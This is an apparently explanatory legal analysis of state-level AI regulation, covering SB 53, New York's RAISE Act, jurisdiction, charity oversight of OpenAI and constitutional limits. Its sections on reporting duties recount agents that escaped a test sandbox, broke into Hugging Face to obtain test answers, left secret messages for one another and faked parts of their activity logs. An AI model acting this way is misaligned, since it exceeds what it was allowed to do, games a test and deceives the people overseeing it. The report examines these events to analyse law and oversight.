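Courts have sometimes upheld punishment for people who had the power to prevent a harm and did not use it. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to prove that he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so, but not that he meant to break the food safety law. His fine was only $250, however, and courts are usually more willing to drop the requirement of intent for a small fine than for a severe punishment, such as barring a company from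 doing business in a state.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also recommends making AI developers criminally liable without proof of intent, but specifically for systemic risks. Mukherjee and Chang would keep the focus on human fault and use the AI system's design as evidence of it. A court would examine what goals the system pursued, what it could predict and what safeguards it had. Such evidence could help prove that a developer ignored an obvious danger, but would help little if the developer had no reason to expect the harm.

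Florida could instead make it a crime to fail to take reasonable precautions against certain serious harms. Under a similar British law, a company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI version could cover a developer that carelessly ran a dangerous test, even if nobody there knew that the agents had escaped, and would protect one that had taken proper care. The fines would have to be far larger than PG&E's to affect how a large developer behaves.

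Legislators would also have to decide which precautions to require, and that is close to writing safety regulations. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, told AFP that a regulatory framework would be "a much more sensible system" than relying on prosecutions.

### Who can bring charges, and where?

The Florida Department of Law Enforcement can investigate a killing in Tallahassee, but the local elected prosecutor, called the state attorney, would normally decide whether to charge anyone. Uthmeier's Office of Statewide Prosecution can generally prosecute only crimes that involve more than one of the state's judicial circuits, the areas its trial courts cover. OpenAI could object that the shooting took place in just one. The University of South Florida killings happened in another part of the state, but Uthmeier would have to show that the two cases were connected. This limit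 wouldn't apply if the state attorney charged OpenAI instead of Uthmeier doing so.

OpenAI makes most of its decisions in San Francisco, but that would not necessarily stop Florida from prosecuting it. In *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), the Supreme Court allowed a state to punish someone who acts elsewhere to cause harm inside the state. Florida law lets the state prosecute a crime that happens only partly in Florida, and in a homicide case a death there can be enough. California's hacking law treats a person who accesses a computer in one state from another as having accessed it in both, so several states might be able to prosecute the same break-in.

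Bringing an executive to trial could be harder than bringing a company. A company can usually answer criminal charges through its lawyers, but a person facing a serious charge generally has to appear in court. The Constitution requires a state to hand over someone who has fled from another state's criminal charges, but an OpenAI executive who was in San Francisco throughout has not fled from Florida. California's governor may still choose to hand over a person whose act in California "intentionally" resulted in a crime in Florida. An executive charged with recklessness could argue that this power does not apply.

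Politics can affect extradition decisions. In 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, refused to extradite a doctor whom Louisiana had charged for prescribing abortion pills to a patient there. Even if California's governor refused to send the executive to Florida, police there could arrest them during a visit.

State and federal prosecutors can both bring charges over the same conduct, so a state does not have to wait for the Justice Department. The Supreme Court reaffirmed this rule by 7 to 2 in *Gamble v. United States* (2019). Alabama had already convicted Terance Gamble of illegally having a gun when federal prosecutors charged him over the same gun. The rule also lets two states prosecute a company for the same act.

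The Justice Department usually avoids a second prosecution unless the first left an important federal interest unprotected. Some states have stricter limits. California generally cannot prosecute a defendant whom another American jurisdiction has already convicted or acquitted of the same act. A federal hacking trial over the Hugging Face break-in could therefore prevent California from bringing its own criminal case, even if the jury acquitted OpenAI.

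## Which state laws were written for AI developers, and who enforces them?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws specifically for companies that build the most powerful AI models. These laws require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain incidents to the state. In California and New York, only the attorney general can sue for penalties if a developer doesn't comply.

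These laws can apply before a model has harmed or misled anyone. A deception case depends on what a company told consumers, but under California's law, a large developer that fails to follow its own safety plan is liable even if no customer has read it.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. The count includes later training that modifies the model, according to the text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

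Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Only a few companies meet the state laws' thresholds, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. A developer could build a dangerous model using less computing power than the threshold and not be covered, so California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions.

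A large developer's safety plan must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The plan must also cover models that the company uses only internally, so it is relevant to tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

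When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months.

SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the government ways to check them, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The law does not set a standard for how safe a model must be. This lets safety plans change as quickly as the technology does, but it also gives companies an incentive to promise little or write vaguely.

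In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own plan required for models with a high cybersecurity risk, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the plan. A judge hearing such a case would have to interpret a plan that the accused company wrote.

The state also has trouble finding out whether companies follow their plans. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic check on compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. At an August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying, Mission Local reported.

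The Hugging Face investigation supports this criticism. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could study the break-in only because OpenAI let them. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, and they could look at only 18 days of activity.

Employees may therefore be the state's best source of information. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish certain employees for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue and ask for an injunction. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

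However, this protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An engineer outside the safety team who noticed agents exchanging forbidden messages might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation of law, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law.

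Penalties under SB 53 depend on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. ChatGPT brought in that much roughly every 22 minutes this spring, so a single penalty would barely affect OpenAI. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for those that don't.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. OpenAI almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer, and the duty applies to unreleased models as well as released ones. The answer therefore depends on whether the break-in was a critical safety incident. There are four kinds:

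- **Compromised weights:** someone gets into, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- **Catastrophe:** a catastrophic risk actually results in harm.
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- **Deception:** a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count during an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

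OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there are no reports of deaths or injuries, and property damage is not enough under the loss-of-control rule. The catastrophe rule probably doesn't apply either. It covers unsupervised cyberattacks, but nothing made public suggests damage anywhere near $1 billion.

The deception rule fits best because METR's report, according to Mission Local, described agents that left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 53 excludes evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion when it says SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

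California would still have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI could answer that the agents carried out the attack only to get the answers to a test. The state could respond that agents able to hide this attack from OpenAI might also be able to hide a much more harmful one. Both arguments are reasonable, and no court appears to have decided the question.

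The Office of Emergency Services has sided with OpenAI so far. One of its deputy directors, Jonathan Snow, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its findings later that month, so he may not have known about the faked logs. His opinion does not bind the attorney general or a judge.

If the duty did apply, OpenAI's deadline was probably August 4, which was 15 days after it connected its agents to the break-in. The company announced its role in a blog post on July 21, but that was not a report to the state. California could also argue that the 15 days began in late May, when an internal team first saw an agent exchanging forbidden messages.

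California does not appear to have brought a claim under SB 53. The caption of Attorney General Rob Bonta's November complaint lists only the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute. But Bonta could also accuse OpenAI of breaking its safety plan, and he would not have to prove that the company was required to report the break-in. He already alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies." If the Preparedness Framework is part of the plan OpenAI published under SB 53, each failure to follow it could cost the company up to $1 million.

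Bonta may prefer the Unfair Competition Law because it lets a judge issue an injunction, while SB 53's enforcement section mentions only penalties. He can also combine the two laws, since a business practice that violates SB 53 can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

### Closing the gap in SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report some failures of their safety controls that increased the risk of a catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt. It would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after OpenAI and others opposed it.

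OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In September, Newsom asked state agencies how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, and how to require outside evaluators and a kill switch. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) also reported that he was considering a special legislative session.

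The agencies' recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, would change the law much more. Under them, the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing during training and before release, and let officials order an emergency shutdown. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their successors. Newsom has already signed bills creating a system of independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors, but legislators would still have to pass the new requirements.

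### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to revise it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with SB 53.

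The two laws now use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and require nearly identical safety plans. The RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at universities. The table gives the main differences, based on *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
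|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Where incident reports go | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
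| Injunctions the attorney general can seek | None in the act itself | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for some safety staff | None in the act itself |
| Registration | No | Yes, for large developers |

New York's shorter deadline would give officials a better chance to respond during an attack. But the act, according to Gluck, defines a critical safety incident the same way SB 53 does, so the Hugging Face break-in would raise the same doubts about whether OpenAI had to report it. The Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, can write rules to clarify the act. The rules could not contradict the act, but they could settle some disputed cases sooner than an amendment would.

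Large developers will also have to file a statement of their ownership and contacts with the department, renew it every two years and help pay for the program. A company that operates a frontier model without a current statement can owe $1,000 a day. This filing requirement is much weaker than licensing because the department does not decide whether the model is safe.

The attorney general sues companies that violate the act, and Letitia James has created a unit to lead this work, according to *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). The department can refer incident reports to her office, so she does not have to rely only on complaints or press coverage.

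Illinois modeled its law on the other two (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois law is the first of the three to require third-party audits. The lack of that requirement is one of the main weaknesses of SB 53.

### Other kinds of AI laws

**Texas** has a broader AI law that took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to companies of any size and forbids a few harmful practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage suicide or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The intent requirement makes the law hard to apply to accidents like the Hugging Face break-in. The 60-day period gives companies little reason to comply before they hear from the state, but it can get a harmful feature fixed without years in court.

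**California's companion chatbot law**, SB 243, also took effect in January 2026. A company that offers such a chatbot must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, and must tell users they are talking to AI if they might reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, it must also remind users it knows are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

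**Minnesota** banned technology that makes fake nude images of real people, and xAI has challenged the law in federal court. A 2025 version of the bill set penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. A ban on one function is easier to check than a safety plan because an investigator can try the tool, but it doesn't address other dangers in the same model.

**Colorado** passed a law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as hiring, housing and lending. Only the attorney general could have enforced it. Businesses objected to the cost, and the legislature delayed the law, then repealed it in 2026 before it took effect. The replacement is narrower and relies more on telling people when automated systems help make decisions about them. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*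 (Sequeira, 2026), the Trump administration had criticized the original law and still cited it after the repeal.

### Should private parties be able to sue?

When only the attorney general can enforce a law, companies face one enforcer who can consider the public interest and overlook minor mistakes. But the attorney general may lack the time or the political will to act. Allowing private suits adds many more enforcers, some of whom may sue over trivial violations to get a settlement.

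Facebook's facial recognition cases show the difference between letting users sue and leaving enforcement to the attorney general. Illinois lets people sue companies that collect their facial data without consent. Users sued Facebook in 2015, and it agreed to pay them $650 million. Texas had a similar law that only its attorney general could enforce, and no attorney general sued under it until 2022. Facebook, by then called Meta, settled for $1.4 billion in 2024, and the money went to the state instead of to users.

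Private suits can also lead to penalties far larger than the harm. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company could violate the same law each time it scanned a person's fingerprint. White Castle, the restaurant chain in that case, estimated that it could owe its workers more than $17 billion. In 2024 legislators limited each person to one recovery.

Private lawsuits are better suited to enforcing chatbot laws than laws about safety plans. A parent may know that a chatbot encouraged a child to hurt himself, can show how it harmed the family, and has a strong reason to sue. But a developer that skips a required risk assessment may not have injured anyone yet, and outsiders may never find out. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so private plaintiffs could not easily use them. The attorney general can demand such records and sue before anyone is hurt.

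Private parties may still be able to sue over violations of SB 53 under California's Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can recover SB 53's civil penalties, but the act does not expressly forbid anyone else to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law. California courts have let private plaintiffs use that law to challenge violations of statutes they could not enforce directly. A customer or competitor would have to show that it lost money or property because of the violation, and OpenAI could argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 entirely to the attorney general.

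## What extra power does the state where a company is based or incorporated have?

Any state can pass a law like SB 53 or sue an AI developer that misleads its residents. In the states where a developer is headquartered or incorporated, courts can also hear any kind of claim against it, and the attorney general can supervise any charity that controls it. For OpenAI, these states are California and Delaware.

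### Which courts have power over a developer

A court can rule against a company only if it has personal jurisdiction, or power over that defendant, which depends on the company's ties to the state. In *Daimler AG v. Bauman* (2014), Argentine residents sued the German carmaker in California, alleging that its Argentine subsidiary had helped a military government kidnap, torture and kill workers. The Supreme Court held that courts in California had no power over Daimler in that case. People can normally sue a company over events anywhere in the world only where it is "at home," which usually means the state where it is incorporated or has its main office.

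Doing a lot of business in a state does not by itself let people sue a company there over harm that happened elsewhere. BNSF Railway had more than 2,000 miles of track and about 2,000 workers in Montana, but in 2017 the Supreme Court held that Montana courts could not hear claims from workers harmed in other states. A state can get around this limit by requiring companies to agree to such lawsuits when they register to do business there. The Court upheld a Pennsylvania law of this kind by 5 to 4 in *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern* (2023), but few states have one.

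OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, and both its nonprofit and its business are Delaware corporations. PBS reported that a Canadian sued the company in June 2026, blaming ChatGPT for her daughter's suicide. Someone in her position can sue OpenAI in California without showing that any of the events happened there, though a judge can refuse a case that another country's courts should hear.

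Florida's courts can hear only claims connected with what OpenAI does in Florida. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the victims of car crashes in Montana and Minnesota sued Ford in those states. The Court allowed the suits, even though Ford had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere, because Ford had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. OpenAI similarly cannot avoid being sued in Florida just because it built ChatGPT in San Francisco. It offers ChatGPT to Floridians, and most of Florida's claims concern what OpenAI told them or how ChatGPT interacted with them.

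Florida would have more trouble with a claim about the Hugging Face break-in unless it could show that the break-in had some link to the state. Even in New York, where Hugging Face is based, OpenAI might contest jurisdiction by arguing that its agents chose the target and that the company itself had not aimed anything at New York. California can avoid this dispute because OpenAI is based there.

A court must also have power over each defendant separately. In *Calder v. Jones* (1984), the Supreme Court let a California actress sue a Florida reporter and editor in California over an article about her, but said that their employer's ties to California did not automatically count as theirs. Florida has sued Altman personally, so it has to show that he himself did something connected with Florida. California would not have to show such a connection, because he lives there.

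A state's courts can have power over a company even when the state's law doesn't apply to what the company did. A Delaware court could hear a consumer case against OpenAI, but Delaware's consumer protection law may not cover something OpenAI did in San Francisco that affected nobody in Delaware. California has a much stronger case for applying its own law because OpenAI also makes most of its decisions about training and testing there.

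### What *Briskin v. Shopify* changed for online services

In April 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, largely rejected online companies' argument that a website open to everyone is not aimed at any particular state. The law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the ruling and recounts the facts in *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law*. A shopper named Briskin bought something from an online store. Shopify, a Canadian company that processed the order, put tracking software on his computer and allegedly added his data to its own consumer database. He sued in California, but a trial judge and then a panel of three appeals judges had decided that California's courts had no power over Shopify before the April 2025 ruling.

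A larger group of the court's judges reversed that decision. They dropped the "differential targeting" requirement, under which an online company with no physical presence in a state had to target that state specifically before it could be sued there, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Substantially Expands Personal Jurisdiction Over E-Commerce Businesses* (2025). A company that knowingly deals with a person in California can now be sued there over those dealings, even if it treats people in every state the same way.

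*Briskin* probably makes little difference to most claims about ChatGPT, because OpenAI has accounts and paid subscriptions with people in every state, so *Ford* may be enough. *Briskin* matters more for developers that reach people through another company's product, as Shopify did. Suppose a toy company sells a talking doll that sends children's conversations to an AI developer. If the developer knew that a family was in Arizona and kept their child's data, the family could use *Briskin* to argue that the developer had dealt with them directly.

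The ruling binds only federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers western states and not Florida, and attorneys general usually try to stay in state court. The law firm Wiley's *Ninth Circuit Privacy Ruling Could Be Used to Expand Potential Forums* (2025) calls the decision an outlier, so judges elsewhere may not follow it.

### How two states came to supervise OpenAI

California and Delaware have a second kind of power over OpenAI because it began as a charity. Its founders set up a Delaware nonprofit in 2015 to make sure artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most work, would benefit all of humanity. A charity has no owners who can sue if its directors misuse its assets, so the law gives that job to the attorney general. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity," according to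 the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. In December 2024 his office wrote to OpenAI about its plan to become a for-profit company. The Markup (2025) reports that in the letter the office cited OpenAI's founding documents, which irrevocably dedicate its assets to its charitable purpose, and asked what those assets were worth.

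Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had started her review that October. Observers saw the state as "fairly hands off" with both businesses and nonprofits, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), but Jennings hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control over the business. After Jennings and Bonta pressed it, the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a public purpose.

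The two attorneys general had a lot of bargaining power at that point. Either could have sued to stop the deal, and a long delay would have been expensive because the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its planned investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) described Delaware's approval as a critical regulatory hurdle.

### What OpenAI promised

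Both states announced on October 28, 2025 that they would not object. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not investors' profits.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk limits would allow it.
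- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors must not also be directors of the company.

OpenAI made further promises in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). The committee effectively gets a right to approve the company's actions on safety. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations. The nonprofit must also give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as changing who controls the company or moving either headquarters out of California. Bonta can hire experts to review those changes at the nonprofit's expense.

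These conditions gave the two states influence over safety decisions that consumer protection law rarely affects until something goes wrong. But they depend heavily on whether the nonprofit is willing to overrule the business. A critic named Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The conditions do not fully resolve his objection, since most of the nonprofit's directors can still serve on both boards. The Safety and Security Committee had authority over how OpenAI developed models, but there is no public sign that it intervened before the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

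The California agreement also has a large gap because it does not specifically require OpenAI to report safety incidents. It does require notice of changes to OpenAI's structure and to the committee's authority. The promise of timely information might cover an agent's escape from a test, but OpenAI could argue that such a general promise left the details to the company.

### How the states can enforce the promises

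California and OpenAI agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle any dispute over their memorandum, and neither can end the agreement alone. But the memorandum sets no penalties, and breaking it is not contempt of court because it is not a court order. Bonta would first have to sue and win an order telling OpenAI to comply.

He could also reopen the question of the restructuring. His decision not to object depended on OpenAI giving him accurate and complete information. If it had hidden an important fact, he could argue that he was no longer bound by that decision. Undoing the restructuring after more than a year of investment in the new company would be very disruptive, so a judge would probably prefer a narrower remedy, such as giving the nonprofit's committee more independence.

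Bonta does not seem to have used these powers over the break-in so far. The caption of his November complaint cites neither charity law nor the 2025 agreement. Claims based on either could still help him, because he would only have to show that OpenAI broke a promise or that its directors neglected the charity's mission, not that the company misled customers or endangered the public.

Jennings can sue OpenAI's directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specializes in disputes over how companies are run. Under Delaware law, anyone who becomes a director or senior officer of a Delaware corporation consents to be sued there over their duties, so Altman could not object that he lives in California. Delaware's courts can also cancel the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. A judge is very unlikely to do that to a company with hundreds of millions of customers, but could order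 the directors to follow the nonprofit's mission.

Baker reported that by early November 2026, Jennings's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the break-in. Delaware could use its consumer protection law, as Alabama has used its own. But Jennings can also ask questions that Alabama cannot easily turn into a case, such as what the Safety and Security Committee knew in late May and whether the company's directors put safety ahead of profit when testing resumed in July. If the committee never heard about the warning signs, that would suggest the 2025 conditions had failed in practice, even if OpenAI had formally complied with them.

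These charity powers will not help much with other developers such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, because no charity controls them. Anthropic is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, but Delaware generally leaves it to such a corporation's larger shareholders to enforce its purpose, and they may care more about profit.

### Several leading developers in one state

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the San Francisco Bay Area. In his 2024 veto message for SB 1047, Newsom said California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

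California's courts can order anyone in the state to testify at a trial. A Florida court cannot make a former OpenAI engineer travel from San Francisco to testify in a civil case. Florida's lawyers would have to get a California subpoena and question the engineer there. Most states have adopted a simple procedure for this, so it usually causes delay and expense more than lost evidence. Searches are harder for Florida, because California investigators can take a warrant to OpenAI's offices but Florida's would need California's help.

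An attorney general investigating a company from another state can run into similar trouble. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General (2026) orders OpenAI to appear before his office and defines the company to include all its employees and board members. If some of them refused, OpenAI could argue that Alabama had no power over people who had never dealt with the state. But a company's home state isn't guaranteed cooperation either. Bonta says OpenAI resisted his subpoenas despite its promise to keep his office informed.

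One state's rules on training AI models can become national practice, because a developer usually trains a model once and offers it across the country. It cannot easily train one version under California's rules and another under Ohio's. If California made developers test dangerous models on sealed computers, the precaution would benefit people everywhere, though customers everywhere might also pay more. Rules about how a chatbot behaves are less likely to affect other states, because a company can change the chatbot's settings from state to state.

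Companies in other industries have applied California's rules elsewhere even where they could have treated customers differently. Microsoft extended the main rights in California's 2018 privacy law to customers throughout the United States. Other states also copy California's laws. In 2002 California passed the first state law requiring companies to tell people about stolen personal data, and by 2018 every other state had one. New York and Illinois have already used SB 53 as a model.

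California has a financial reason to be lenient with its AI companies. The 2025 agreement records that OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside its promises on safety and charitable assets. Staying in the state does nothing for OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity, so it is an odd commitment for a charity regulator to bargain for.

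California also taxes the gains that employees make on company shares. OpenAI has taken the first steps toward selling its shares to the public, so an order that made testing safer but sharply reduced the company's value could also reduce the state's tax revenue.

Companies have used this dependence. In 2024 OpenAI warned that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring, though OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if California sued. OpenAI's commitment to stay is weaker than Bonta's statement suggests, because the company can leave if the nonprofit's board decides that its mission or legal duties require a move.

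Some technology companies have left California. Elon Musk moved Tesla's headquarters to Texas in 2021 after a dispute with California officials over pandemic closures. In 2024 he said he would move SpaceX and X there too, citing a California law on transgender students. None of these moves was about AI regulation, and no other leading AI developer appears to have followed.

Moving would also free OpenAI from only part of California's control. The Supreme Court held in *Hertz v. Friend* (2010) that a company's main office is where its top executives actually direct it, so renting an address in Austin would not be enough. After a real move, OpenAI would still have to obey California's consumer protection law when it sold ChatGPT to Californians, and it could still owe penalties for what it did before it left. It would mainly escape California's control over tests that it ran entirely in its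 new state. To gain that, it might have to persuade thousands of specialists to leave the place where its competitors are hiring.

So far, California's dependence on AI companies has weakened its laws more clearly than its enforcement. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, after the industry opposed it, but Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI a year after praising its decision to stay in California.

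Delaware depends even more on keeping companies. Taxes and fees from the more than 2 million companies with a legal home there bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, according to Spotlight Delaware. Companies can also leave Delaware much more easily than California, because changing the state of incorporation doesn't require anyone to move. Tesla moved its incorporation out of Delaware in 2024, after a Delaware judge canceled Musk's pay package. The next year, Delaware gave controlling shareholders more protection from lawsuits. When OpenAI agreed to the 2025 conditions, Governor Matt Meyer celebrated that it had kept "calling Delaware its corporate home" (Delaware Office of the Governor, *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI*, 2025).

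Voters in other states, such as Arkansas, cannot vote for or against California Attorney General Rob Bonta, even though his suit could change the AI models they use. They have some protection because their own attorney general can sue over harm in their state and their members of Congress can propose national rules. But they have little say if California decides that the jobs justify a risky test.

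A Delaware proposal shows how one state's choices could put people elsewhere at risk. A state committee wants to let AI agents run entire businesses, called Artificial Intelligence Companies, as an experiment. Spotlight Delaware reports that owners would not automatically be liable for what the AI did, and that applicants could ask for an exemption from any Delaware regulation. States usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to decide when its owners must pay its debts. If such a company caused someone in Ohio to lose their savings and had no money to repay them, Delaware law might therefore protect its owners from having to pay. Delaware's secretary of state has said that a new type of company would be a huge benefit to the state's revenues. The legislature is not due to consider the proposal until 2027, but a congressional oversight committee has already questioned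 it, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

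## What limits do the Constitution and existing federal law put on the states?

A Florida judge's order or a California statute could change AI models that people use in every state. The Constitution and federal law limit both. AI developers rely mainly on the Constitution's protections for interstate commerce and free speech, and on Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites.

When a state sues in state court, a state judge usually rules on these defenses first, because a federal defense does not by itself move a case to federal court. OpenAI could eventually ask the US Supreme Court to review a constitutional ruling, but the Court declines most requests. A company that objects to a new statute can get to federal court faster by suing the attorney general there before anyone enforces the law, as xAI did in Minnesota.

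### Can a state control what a developer does elsewhere?

Courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not discriminate against that commerce or unduly burden it, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. This doctrine is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state would probably violate it by exempting local AI companies from its safety rules. California's SB 53 has no such exemption.

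Companies have long argued that this rule also forbids state laws that in practice control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected most of that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers in Iowa had to change their barns or give up the California market. All nine justices agreed that effects in other states do not automatically make a law invalid, and the Court rejected the producers' challenge by 5 to 4.

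A court can still strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly outweighs its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* accepted that test, but companies rarely win under it, partly because judges are reluctant to weigh a business's costs against benefits such as public safety.

Under *Ross*, Florida could probably require certain safeguards in any model that OpenAI offers to Floridians, even if engineers in San Francisco had to build them. But Attorney General James Uthmeier wants OpenAI to stop developing new models until outsiders approve its safeguards. A pork producer can avoid California's law by not selling there, but OpenAI could not avoid Uthmeier's order by leaving the Florida market, because the order would cover models that nobody in Florida could use.

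*Ross* did not approve laws that directly regulate dealings entirely outside a state. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, blocked a Minnesota law against steep price increases for generic drugs because it applied to sales between companies in other states. OpenAI could make the same objection to a Florida order about training in California.

The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits a state's power to punish. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), a Utah jury ordered an insurer to pay $145 million in punitive damages in one couple's case, after hearing about the company's practices across the country. The Supreme Court threw out the award. It held that a state cannot punish conduct that was lawful where it occurred, and that a state usually has no legitimate interest in punishing unlawful conduct that occurred in another state.

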